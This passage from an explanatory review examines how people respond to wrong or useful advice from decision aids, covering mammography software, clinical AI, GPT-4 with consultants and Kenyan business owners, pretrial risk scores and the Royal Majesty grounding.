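In some experiments people accept most wrong advice, and in others they reject most of it. When Shaw and Nave's participants consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, they followed it 80% of the time, while the quiz teams seldom gave up a right answer. The results differ partly because the quiz figure leaves out people who would have been wrong anyway, and the chatbot figure includes them.

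A fairer comparison would use the share of right answers that people lost after seeing wrong advice. For Shaw and Nave's puzzles, that share is an estimate, because nobody answered before consulting the chatbot. If those who opened it would otherwise have done as well as people working alone, its wrong answers cut their accuracy from 46% to about 19%, so they lost about 58% of their right answers.

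| | Answered before seeing advice? | Right answers lost after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, for people who opened the chatbot | No | About 58% (estimate) |
| Judgements about art | Yes | 33% |
| Dermatology | Yes | 15% |
| Quiz teams with no AI on their side | Yes | 13% |

The art and dermatology figures come from the studies Liu reanalysed. The gap is smaller than before but still large, and several differences between the experiments could explain it.

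People who answer first can compare the advice with their own answer, and may not want to abandon a view they have already stated. They may also keep wrong answers, as the dermatology group usually did. But the quiz teams, who also answered first, changed most of their wrong answers when an AI offered the right one.

The difference may come from how confident people were. Quiz teams that were confident in a wrong first answer missed the AI's help in 17% of cases, compared with 1% for unsure teams. When a team had no answer or little confidence in it, it adopted an AI's answer 96% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants faced obscure questions about films, so they probably also had no answer or little confidence in one.

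This could also explain part of the effect of expertise. Experts are more often sure of their answer, so they resist bad advice better, but they may also resist good advice. Sieck and Arkes describe a 1986 experiment in which people picked the winners of baseball's Most Valuable Player award. The researchers gave them a simple rule that would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball were more confident, used the rule less and picked fewer winners.

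Finally, people who choose to consult a tool may do so because they don't know the answer, and they are then likely to accept the tool's. The acceptance rate will therefore be higher in an experiment that counts only these people than in one that shows advice to everybody. Choice can't be the whole explanation, since wrong answers did about as much damage in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments when people saw them without asking. No experiment described here varied the order of answering, the user's expertise and the choice to consult separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. An acceptance rate from one design is therefore a poor guide to what people will do in another.

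## Have decision aids made doctors and patients worse off?

Radiologists have used software to help them read mammograms (breast X-rays) since the late 1990s. Researchers can therefore compare readings made with and without the software for hundreds of thousands of real patients, including cases where the software itself made mistakes.

### Software that marks suspicious areas

Computer-aided detection software scans a mammogram for possible signs of cancer, such as masses and tiny calcium deposits, and marks areas that a radiologist might overlook. The radiologist should read the images first, then look at the marks and decide whether any justify calling the woman back for more tests.

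An early test suggested that the software raised radiologists' sensitivity, the share of cancers they flag, but lowered their specificity, the share of healthy women they clear. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003), 19 radiologists read 120 mammograms, 31 of them from women who developed cancer after a negative screening. With the software, the radiologists identified cancer in 42% of the readings where it was present, compared with 32% without it. They also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings with the software, compared with 17% without it.

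About a quarter of the women in this test had cancer, compared with about five in 1,000 in ordinary screening. If the software had the same effects there, it would find about one extra cancer in every 2,000 women and cause about 140 extra false alarms.

Records from American clinics fit this estimate quite well. Of 43 mammography facilities in three states, seven adopted the software between 1998 and 2002.

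| Seven facilities that adopted the software | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| Women recalled per 1,000 screenings | 101 | 132 |
| Biopsies per 1,000 screenings | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | 4.15 | 4.20 |

The fall in specificity was far too large to be due to chance, but the rise in sensitivity could easily have been due to chance, because only 156 of the mammograms read with the software came from women with cancer. If the rise was real, the software found one more cancer for about every 157 extra recalls and 15 extra biopsies. Someone who thinks finding a cancer earlier is worth 157 false alarms could still call this an improvement. But some of the extra cancers may have been ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous. Its share of the cancers found rose from 28%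 to 37%.

Use of computer-aided detection software grew quickly after Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, raised its payments for it in 2002. By 2008, radiologists were using it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). The study compared 495,818 digital mammograms that radiologists read with the software between 2003 and 2009 with 129,807 read without it. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, and specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 screenings in both groups. Excluding each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference, so inexperience doesn't explain the lack of benefit.

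These averages suggest that the software, which cost more than $400 million a year, was useless rather than harmful. The results were worse for 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, often because they worked at more than one site. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this result because it comes from a subgroup. At the study's average cancer rate, these radiologists' unaided readings would have included only about 230 cancers, so the six-point gap amounts to about 15 cancers. The sites may also have differed in ways other than their use of the software.

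Still, a plausible explanation is that radiologists assume unmarked areas are normal and so overlook abnormalities that the software missed. In an earlier experiment that Lehman and colleagues cite, radiologists were less likely to judge a visible lesion abnormal if the software had left it unmarked.

### The same marks, different readers

Even when the software has no effect on average, it can help some readers and hinder others. In *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013), Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed a British experiment in which 50 professionals read the same 180 mammograms with and without the software. The original researchers had found no significant effect on average.

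The reanalysis ranked readers by how well they distinguished cancers from normal cases without the software, and ranked the 60 cancers by how many readers missed them. With the software, the 44 weaker readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers, while the six strongest readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder ones. Because there were many more weaker readers, their small gain amounts to about 32 extra detections, compared with about 13 lost by the strongest.

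The software correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 harder ones. Its errors therefore overlapped with those of its users, which limits how much any reader can gain from a tool. The strongest readers' detection rate could fall further on the harder cancers, since they found 40% of them without the software and the other readers found 29%.

The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers chose the dividing lines after seeing the results. Some of the six strongest readers may also have ranked so high partly because they were lucky in the unaided session, in which case they would probably have done worse in any other session. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this was unlikely to matter much, but six readers are too few to rule it out.

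Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues had stronger evidence for the general point that missing marks can mislead. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (2004), they selected cases in which the software had failed to mark many of the cancers. Radiologists found significantly fewer of the cancers in this set with the software than without it.

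### Wrong advice compared with no advice

Newer tools use machine learning and make fewer mistakes, but a mistake can still mislead the person reading the scan. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten experienced readers from the British screening programme to judge 60 mammograms alone and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the system missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% alone to 39% with the system.

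However, on 14 normal mammograms that the system wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared a median of 39% with the system, compared with 21% without it. The system displayed any area that it scored at least 10 out of 100 for suspicion. A low score may have reassured readers who were already suspicious, which would make the "false alarm" useful advice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on a radiology news site, shows a normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly flagged it when they worked alone, but only two did so with the system.

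The researchers deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong. The system missed 14 of the 40 cancers in the test. At that rate, readers would need to gain about 17 points of sensitivity on the other 26 to find as many cancers with the system as they did alone. If the system missed one cancer in ten, and readers' sensitivity on the missed cancers fell by the same amount, they would need to gain less than four points on the rest.

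Results may be better on a more ordinary set of cases. Hall (2025) describes an experiment from the same year in which 12 radiologists read 150 screening mammograms with and without AI. With the AI, they were slightly better at ranking cancers as more suspicious than normal cases, and their sensitivity and specificity did not fall.

Some widely quoted studies did not measure how well people do without the aid. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a rating supposedly from an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

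| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong | Average if 30% of advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The first two columns show that the advice influenced accuracy very strongly, but they compare wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice. An inexperienced radiologist whose accuracy fell from 80% to 20% might have scored 50% alone, and then right advice would have helped her as much as wrong advice harmed her. The advice left a group worse off only if the group's accuracy alone would have been higher than the figure in the last column. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, also cautions that the AI was simulated, so the results cannot be applied directly to real tools.

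Because the baseline is missing, the table also can't show whether experience reduced the harm from wrong advice. Very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than the others, but their accuracy may have fallen further. If they would have been right 80% of the time alone and the inexperienced group 50%, wrong advice would have lowered the very experienced group's accuracy by about 35 points and the inexperienced group's by about 30. This would fit the earlier finding that the strongest readers were harmed most by missing marks.

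Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, did measure how accurate clinicians were without AI. Clinicians in 13 American states read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. In the two cases they judged without AI, they were right 73% of the time. An ordinary AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points if it also showed which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it.

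For some cases the researchers used models with a built-in bias, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points from the baseline, or by 9.1 points when they came with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density (University of Michigan, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*), but most of the loss of accuracy remained.

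One can estimate from these figures that AI without explanations would leave a hospital's clinicians worse off on average if the bias affected more than about one case in five. The threshold would rise to about one in three if the AI came with explanations.

### Language models that mislead doctors

Trials of language models, too, often lack a comparison with unaided judgement. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 44 doctors in Pakistan to receive GPT-4o's recommendations on six cases, either unaltered or with errors planted in three of them. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in the use of AI. Those who received the errors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others.

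The gap of about 12 points is an average over all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those cases by about 23 points. But every doctor in the trial had the model's advice, so the trial can't show whether the misled doctors did worse than they would have without it.

In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, lists of possible diagnoses from a language model significantly helped less experienced doctors but not specialists. The less experienced doctors gained much less when the model's answers were biased. That is a reason to want a better model, but it doesn't mean the doctors would have been better off without one.

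Wrong advice can make clinicians perform worse than they would unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that wrong AI recommendations had this effect in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Right recommendations reportedly made a correct decision ten times as likely. This presumably refers to the odds, because a probability can rise tenfold only if it starts at 10% or less.

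Such effects are harder to find in a working clinic. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a 2026 randomised trial in which the researchers tested whether doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could not distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. The researchers took this as evidence against direct copying. It is weaker evidence against influence, because a doctor can adopt a wrong idea from a chatbot and write it up in her usual way.

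More often, doctors gain little from a model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through up to six cases. The median score was 76% for doctors who could use a language model as well as their usual resources and 74% for those with only the usual resources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement.

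### Why useful predictions may not help

One explanation for such results comes from an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. Professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI program's predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history, stating their probabilities as well as their decisions. On average, their assessments improved when they saw the clinical history but not when they saw the program's predictions, even though the program was more accurate than most of them.

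The program's confident predictions helped the radiologists, but its uncertain ones did harm. Agarwal and colleagues traced the lost benefit to two errors. The radiologists gave the program's evidence too little weight compared with their own. They also treated the two sources as independent, although both relied largely on the same image.

An invented example shows how these errors interact. Suppose half of a group of patients have a disease. For one patient, the program's evidence is eight to one in favour of disease, and the radiologist's own reading is two to one for or against it. Suppose also that the program has already used everything the radiologist can see, so her reading adds nothing. The correct probability of disease is then 8/9, or 89%, whichever way she reads the image.

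If she treats the two readings as independent, she multiplies their odds together. If she also gives the program only half its proper weight, she first takes the square root of its odds, which turns eight to one into about 2.8 to one.

| Probability of disease | Her reading favours disease | Her reading counts against disease |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 89% | 89% |
| Treats the readings as independent | 94% | 80% |
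| Also gives the program half weight | 85% | 59% |

When the two readings agree, counting the same evidence twice makes her too confident, but she underweights the program by enough to end up slightly below the correct figure. When they disagree, both errors move her away from the correct figure. A doctor who treats patients whose probability is above 70% would wrongly leave this one untreated.

Telling radiologists to trust the program more would therefore correct only one of the errors. In the example, when the two readings agree, giving the program its full weight would raise her confidence from 85% to 94%, making her overconfident. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid both errors, it would be better to give each case to either the radiologist alone or the program alone. But the radiologist may have information from the clinical history that the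 program lacks, and the hospital would lose it by giving the case to the program alone.

### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients face a different problem, because they have to describe the case before they can get advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home.

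When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right action in about 56%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 35% of cases and chose the right action in less than 45%. In the control group, about 47% named a relevant condition, and people chose the right action about as often as those using the models.

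Although the chatbots could name a relevant condition 95% of the time, they left people worse at naming one and no better at deciding where to go. Deciding where to go probably matters more, because someone who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to have named the disease.

The control group also had help, as many of its members used a search engine. The trial therefore shows that the chatbots were no better than people's usual sources of help, but not whether they were better than no help. The comparison with usual sources is more useful for someone choosing between a chatbot and a search engine.

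In the conversations, users lost some of the benefit of the models' knowledge at two points. First, they often left out important details, as people do when they don't know which symptoms matter. Second, although the models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds of the conversations, users included one in their final answers only about half as often. The models usually mentioned several conditions, and users had little basis for choosing between them.

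All three models date from 2024, and users may get better questions from newer ones. The participants also imagined their symptoms from a written description, whereas someone who is ill can notice more and has a stronger reason to persist. But a higher score on medical questions would not by itself solve the problem, because the models already scored very high on their own.

### AI that decides how many people look

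The best evidence that AI can help in mammography comes from Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this procedure or to screening with AI support.

In the Swedish trial, the AI gave each examination in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores from 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI was mainly used to direct radiologists' attention to the women most likely to have cancer. It also marked suspicious areas, but only on examinations with higher scores. The older software put marks on ordinary mammograms, and radiologists had to dismiss nearly all of those marks. Lehman and colleagues calculated that even on the most optimistic view, the older software would produce between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks for each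 extra cancer found.

The researchers published results on cancer detection in 2025. In January 2026 they added the number of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due.

| | With AI support | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women recalled | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
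| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI support led to about two extra recalls and 1.4 extra cancers found per 1,000 women. With the older American software, there were about 157 recalls for each extra cancer found. Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings.

Some cancers would never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not always a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, more of which should have appeared later if the AI had led radiologists to miss dangerous tumours. The rate with AI support was 12% lower than in the standard group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The whole interval was below the preset non-inferiority margin of 20% higher, so AI support passed, but the trial doesn't prove that it reduces interval cancers.

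The Swedish trial changed both the information that radiologists saw and the number who read each mammogram, so it can't show whether seeing a risk score makes a radiologist more accurate. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a trial of 31,057 women, has a similar limitation because it compared one reader using the older software with two readers. A radiologist who sees a low score may read the mammogram less carefully than she would have without it. Any such harm in Sweden did not noticeably raise the overall number of interval cancers, either because it was small or because benefits elsewhere offset it.

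The results come from one AI system in one region of Sweden, where radiologists recall only about 2% of women. A clinic that recalls 10%, or that normally uses one reader, might get a different result. The trial also did not test whether years of reading with AI weakens radiologists' unaided skill, as regular use may have done for some endoscopists.

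## What have field studies found in business and the courts?

Business owners and judges rarely find out whether they were right as clearly as a radiologist can from a biopsy. A shop's profits depend on much more than its owner's decisions, and a judge who keeps someone in jail never learns what that person would have done if released. Researchers have still run randomised experiments with decision aids in both settings.

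### Consultants and a misleading spreadsheet

In 2023, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues tested GPT-4 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group (*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, 2026). Current models are much more capable, so the scores are out of date, but how the consultants behaved when the model was wrong is still informative.

All the consultants first did a similar task alone. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and training in using it. About half of the consultants worked on up to 18 tasks involved in launching a new shoe, from proposing ideas to drafting a press release. GPT-4 had done such work well in pretests.

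The other half advised an imaginary company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received notes from interviews with company insiders and a spreadsheet of financial data. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers adjusted the case over several pretests, aiming for one that consultants would usually solve but GPT-4 would get wrong without a lot of guidance.

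| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe tasks: average quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe tasks: share completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Brand case: right recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Brand case: coherence of the argument (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe tasks, GPT-4 helped both the consultants who had done well on the first task and those who had done badly, but it helped those who had done badly more. On the brand case, consultants with GPT-4 were right 19 percentage points less often than those without it. At least 19 in every 100 therefore gave a wrong recommendation that they would not have given alone, although they were free to ignore the model.

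Training seems to have made this worse. The 11-point gap between trained and untrained consultants using GPT-4 could be due to chance, but the trained group also spent the least time on the case. Perhaps they learned to use the model more effectively but not to recognize when they should doubt it.

The people who graded the arguments didn't know which brand was right. They found recommendations written with GPT-4 more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong. A manager who judged the reports by how well they were argued would have preferred those from the group that made the most mistakes.

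Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one case of this kind. Because they designed it so that GPT-4 would fail, it can't show how often the model harmed consultants' ordinary work. Nobody did both the shoe tasks and the brand case, so the experiment also can't show whether good results on easier work make people less careful with harder work.

The researchers didn't measure how reliable the consultants thought GPT-4 was. But a sensible choice to save time is unlikely to explain the errors, because the firm offered no reward for finishing early and gave the best performers special recognition, which could affect their bonuses.

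### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

The brand case had one right answer, but a shop owner also has to decide which problems to work on. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) studied 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses such as food stalls, poultry farms and internet cafés. The researchers gave about half of the owners, chosen at random, an adviser built on GPT-4 that they could message on WhatsApp. It usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other owners received links to business training guides, which earlier research suggested hardly anyone would use. The researchers then asked all the owners about their revenue and profits four times over two months.

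On average, the adviser made no clear difference. The researchers had also planned to compare owners whose businesses had performed above and below the median before the trial. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the weaker performers did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while the stronger ones may have done over 15% better.

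This subgroup result is more reliable than most. Researchers who split their data in enough ways will eventually find a difference by chance, but Otis and colleagues registered this split in advance as one of only three. The other two, by gender and by earlier use of ChatGPT, showed no clear difference. When Otis and colleagues correct for the number of tests, in the appendix to the published version, the loss among weaker performers remains statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the gain among stronger performers doesn't (p = 0.09). The evidence that the adviser harmed some owners is therefore stronger than the evidence that it helped others.

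The researchers compared the weaker performers with similar owners who had no adviser. Some of the weaker performers had probably just had a few bad months, and their profits would have recovered anyway, but the other owners' profits should have recovered just as much, so this doesn't explain the result.

There are still reasons for caution. Owners reported their own figures, and two months is a short time to judge a business decision. A price cut, for example, may lose money at first and attract loyal customers later. The results are also weaker when performance is measured on a scale similar to a logarithm, though Otis and colleagues consider that scale unsuitable because it distorts the figures for businesses that earn almost nothing.

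### Why the same advice helped some owners and hurt others

Otis and colleagues found no sign that the stronger performers had asked the adviser better questions than the weaker ones. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics and received similar suggestions. A program that the researchers trained to identify weaker performers from their questions did no better than guessing.

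The researchers asked all the owners to describe recent changes to their businesses. Among weaker performers, 41% of those without the adviser mentioned discounts or advertising, and the adviser raised this share by about 12 percentage points. It had no clear effect on how often stronger performers mentioned them, but stronger performers with the adviser described more unusual changes, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or renting out gaming accessories in an internet café.

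A discount can reduce profit even when it raises sales. In an invented example, a trader buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100. If she cuts the price by 10%, to 90, her profit per item falls from 20 shillings to 10, so she has to sell twice as many to earn the same amount. If sales rose by only half, her shop would be busier but she would earn a quarter less profit.

Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, conclude that the weaker performers lacked the judgement to filter out generic or misleading advice. This is plausible, but the researchers reached this explanation after seeing the results, by analysing the owners' messages and survey answers, and they inferred the owners' judgement from what the owners did. Their tests of the explanations they had planned to examine, such as better management or more use of technology, found no clear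 effects. They also didn't show that the discounts and advertising caused the losses.

Their appendix complicates the explanation, because among owners without the adviser, 55% of stronger performers mentioned discounts or advertising, compared with 41% of weaker ones. The adviser therefore led weaker performers to mention these methods about as often as successful owners already did. The methods may help a business with healthy margins and spare cash but harm one without them. If so, an owner could lose money by following advice that works well for others, even if her judgement is no worse than theirs.

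The losses occurred even though the owners who received the adviser had been warned that its advice might be incorrect or unhelpful and told to think carefully about which suggestions to use.

Other studies have found the opposite pattern. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes experiments in which less experienced customer-support staff and programmers gained the most from AI. Otis and colleagues suggest that the results differ because most earlier experiments used narrow tasks, on which the AI's suggestions were nearly all helpful or nearly all harmful. The Kenyan owners received an average of about two dozen suggestions each, of mixed quality, so much more depended on which ones they chose.

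### How a judge gets a risk score

After an arrest, an American judge usually decides whether the person can go home until the trial, and on what conditions. The judge may require cash bail, a sum the person loses if they don't return to court, and anyone who can't pay it stays in jail.

To build a pretrial risk score, researchers collect records of people whom courts released and note who missed a court date or was arrested again. They identify facts that predict these outcomes, such as age, pending charges and earlier missed court dates, and assign points to each. The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use, uses nine such facts to produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest.

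The judge typically sees the scores alongside a recommendation, such as release, supervision or cash bail. A formula can estimate how often people with similar records miss court, but officials have to decide how much risk justifies keeping someone in jail. A judge who rejects a recommendation may accept the estimate but disagree with the officials about how much risk justifies jail.

### What happened when Kentucky made scores mandatory

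In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson complained that there was almost no evidence on how these tools affected incarceration, crime or racial disparities in practice. She studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law required judges to consider a risk score. The Intercept (2020) reported that the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points in the following months. The rise was greater among people with low or moderate scores. By the beginning of 2016, more than half of the increase had disappeared, and Stevenson said that judges "were going back to their prior ways".

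An opinion article in The Hill reports that the share of people in jail before trial fell only slightly in Kentucky. Many of those released without bail would presumably have paid bail and gone home anyway. The article contrasts Kentucky with Lucas County, Ohio, where the detention rate rose after the court adopted a score, and with New Jersey, where the number of people in jail before trial fell dramatically. New Jersey rewrote its bail rules at the same time, so the whole drop can't be attributed to the score.

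Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, conclude that the effect of a score depends crucially on how judges use it. *Judging Risk*, a study of sentencing in Virginia, found that some judges used scores much more than others, and that judges disagreed about whether they should use them at all.

Judges may also use a score to justify a decision rather than to make it. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) is based on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. The judges were under pressure to process many cases, protect the public and withstand criticism, and in pretrial hearings they cited scores selectively to support punitive decisions. If a judge cites high scores to support detention but ignores low scores that support release, even an accurate score could lead to more people being jailed unnecessarily.

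### Mistakes that nobody can see

A release rate shows whether a score changed judges' decisions, but not whether it improved them. The mistake is visible when a judge releases someone who then misses court, but not when a judge detains someone who would have returned. Even when someone pays cash bail and goes home, their behaviour doesn't show what they would have done without money at stake.

This problem also affects the scores, because their designers can learn only from people judges released. Suppose judges release people with long criminal records only if they have a steady job or a relative who promises to bring them to court. If the formula doesn't include those facts, the data will make everyone with a long record look safer than they are.

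In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) found a way to compare decisions despite the missing outcomes. Their trial randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score and its recommendation. They counted a decision as correct if the judge required cash bail from someone who would otherwise have misbehaved, or didn't require it from someone who would have behaved well without it.

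An invented example with 1,000 cases in each group shows how this works. "Misbehaves" means the person misses court or has a new arrest, and N is the unknown number of people in each group who would behave well without cash bail.

| | Judge alone | Judge with score |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, and the person behaves well | 560 | 590 |
| No cash bail, and the person misbehaves | 140 | 150 |
| Cash bail for someone who didn't need it | N − 560 | N − 590 |
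| Total mistakes | N − 420 | N − 440 |

Nobody knows N, but because the researchers assigned cases at random, it should be about the same in both groups and cancel out when they compare the totals. In this example, the score prevents 30 unnecessary demands for bail but adds ten cases in which someone misbehaves after release, so it prevents 20 mistakes overall, whatever N is. If a case of misbehaviour does more than three times as much harm as an unnecessary demand for bail, the score does more harm than good despite reducing the number of mistakes.

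The method works only if showing the judge the score affects defendants' behaviour solely through the judge's decision. The trial was therefore designed so that defendants didn't know whether the judge had seen the score.

The score is harder to evaluate on its own. When the judge and the score agree, they are right or wrong together. When the judge releases someone whom the score would not have released, researchers can see how that person behaved. But when the judge requires bail and the score would not have, researchers can't tell which was right, so they can only calculate a range by assuming first that all of these people would have misbehaved and then that none would.

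Ben-Michael and colleagues found that seeing the score did not make the judge's cash bail decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with either the score or a language model would have made them less accurate. In the earlier pooled experiments, people who were better than an AI system often still gained from its help, but this judge did not. Finding no improvement doesn't rule out a small loss, and other judges might respond differently. But the result fits the wider research on risk scores in criminal courts. Dyevre (2026) reviewed that research in *Man and machine* and concluded that the scores have had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

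### Who was harmed, and could they tell?

Over-trust is a more plausible explanation for the consultants' mistakes than for the other studies' results, since many consultants apparently accepted a wrong answer on a case they could have solved. The Kenyan owners could act on only some of the suggestions they received, so their losses depended on which ones they chose and whether those suited their businesses. Judges often overrode the scores. In the trial, the judge was more accurate than the score, so following the score more closely would probably have led to more mistakes.

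An average can hide harm in each of these settings. In Kenya, gains among stronger businesses may have offset losses among weaker ones. A consulting firm that used GPT-4 mostly for work like the shoe tasks could see better results overall while a few clients received persuasive but wrong advice. In a court, one judge might use scores to release more people and another to detain more, with no change in the total. The court studies described here don't show whether any particular group of defendants was left worse off.

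People harmed by a decision aid may not be able to tell. During the Kenyan trial, average monthly profits rose by more than a quarter both with and without the adviser, according to the appendix by Otis and colleagues. An owner could therefore have earned 10% less than she would have without the adviser, still seen her profits grow, and reasonably credited the adviser for the growth.

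## What do disasters blamed on trust in a tool show?

A ship running aground is obvious, whereas the owner of a small business may never find out that an adviser cost her money. After a disaster, investigators can question the people involved and work out what the tool displayed, what other evidence those people had and why they didn't use it. Five disasters have become standard examples of people trusting a tool too much, but the records support that explanation much better in some cases than in others.

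### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

On 10 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran aground near Nantucket Island. It was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the voyage in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997).

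The autopilot took the ship's position from a GPS receiver. About an hour after the ship left Bermuda, the cable to the receiver's antenna came loose, and the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The estimates left out the effects of wind and current, which slowly pushed the ship towards the coast while the map on the bridge showed it on its planned track.

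The receiver chirped for one second and displayed "SOL" and "DR" in small type. But it stood in the chart room behind the main console, and the installer hadn't connected the external alarm. The receiver also marked its data as invalid, but the designers of the autopilot hadn't programmed it to look for that mark.

The officers relied on a different alarm, which sounded if the GPS position was more than 200 metres from the autopilot's own calculated position. The autopilot used dead reckoning, based on speed and heading data. Once the receiver lost the satellites, it did the same with the same data, so the two positions were nearly identical and the alarm stayed silent. The captain had his officers plot the ship's position by hand every hour, but they copied the position from the GPS, so this check could not reveal a GPS error either.

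The crew could have checked the ship's position against a second radio system, Loran-C. It showed the correct position at the site of the grounding, and the NTSB found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier. The depth alarm was still at its harbour setting of zero. At the usual setting of three metres, it might have warned the crew as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.

On the last evening, the chief officer saw a radar target where he expected the buoy that marked the entrance to the shipping lanes. It was probably a different buoy, about 15 miles from the one he expected, and glare from the setting sun kept him from checking by eye. The second officer, who took over from him, never saw the next buoy but told the captain that he had. He later explained that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, and finally blue and white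 water straight ahead, but the second officer took no action.

This case is strong evidence of over-trust. The NTSB put the officers' "overreliance" first in its statement of the probable cause, although it also blamed the cruise line's training, the design of the system and the second officer's failure to respond. The investigators partly inferred what the officers believed, writing that the officers "may have believed" that years of reliable service made a second source unnecessary. The second officer's reason for his false report is more direct evidence of what he believed. Inattention probably contributed too, and the autopilot's manual contained a warning that a navigator could lose interest in watching a system that worked faultlessly.

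### Friendly aircraft that looked like missiles

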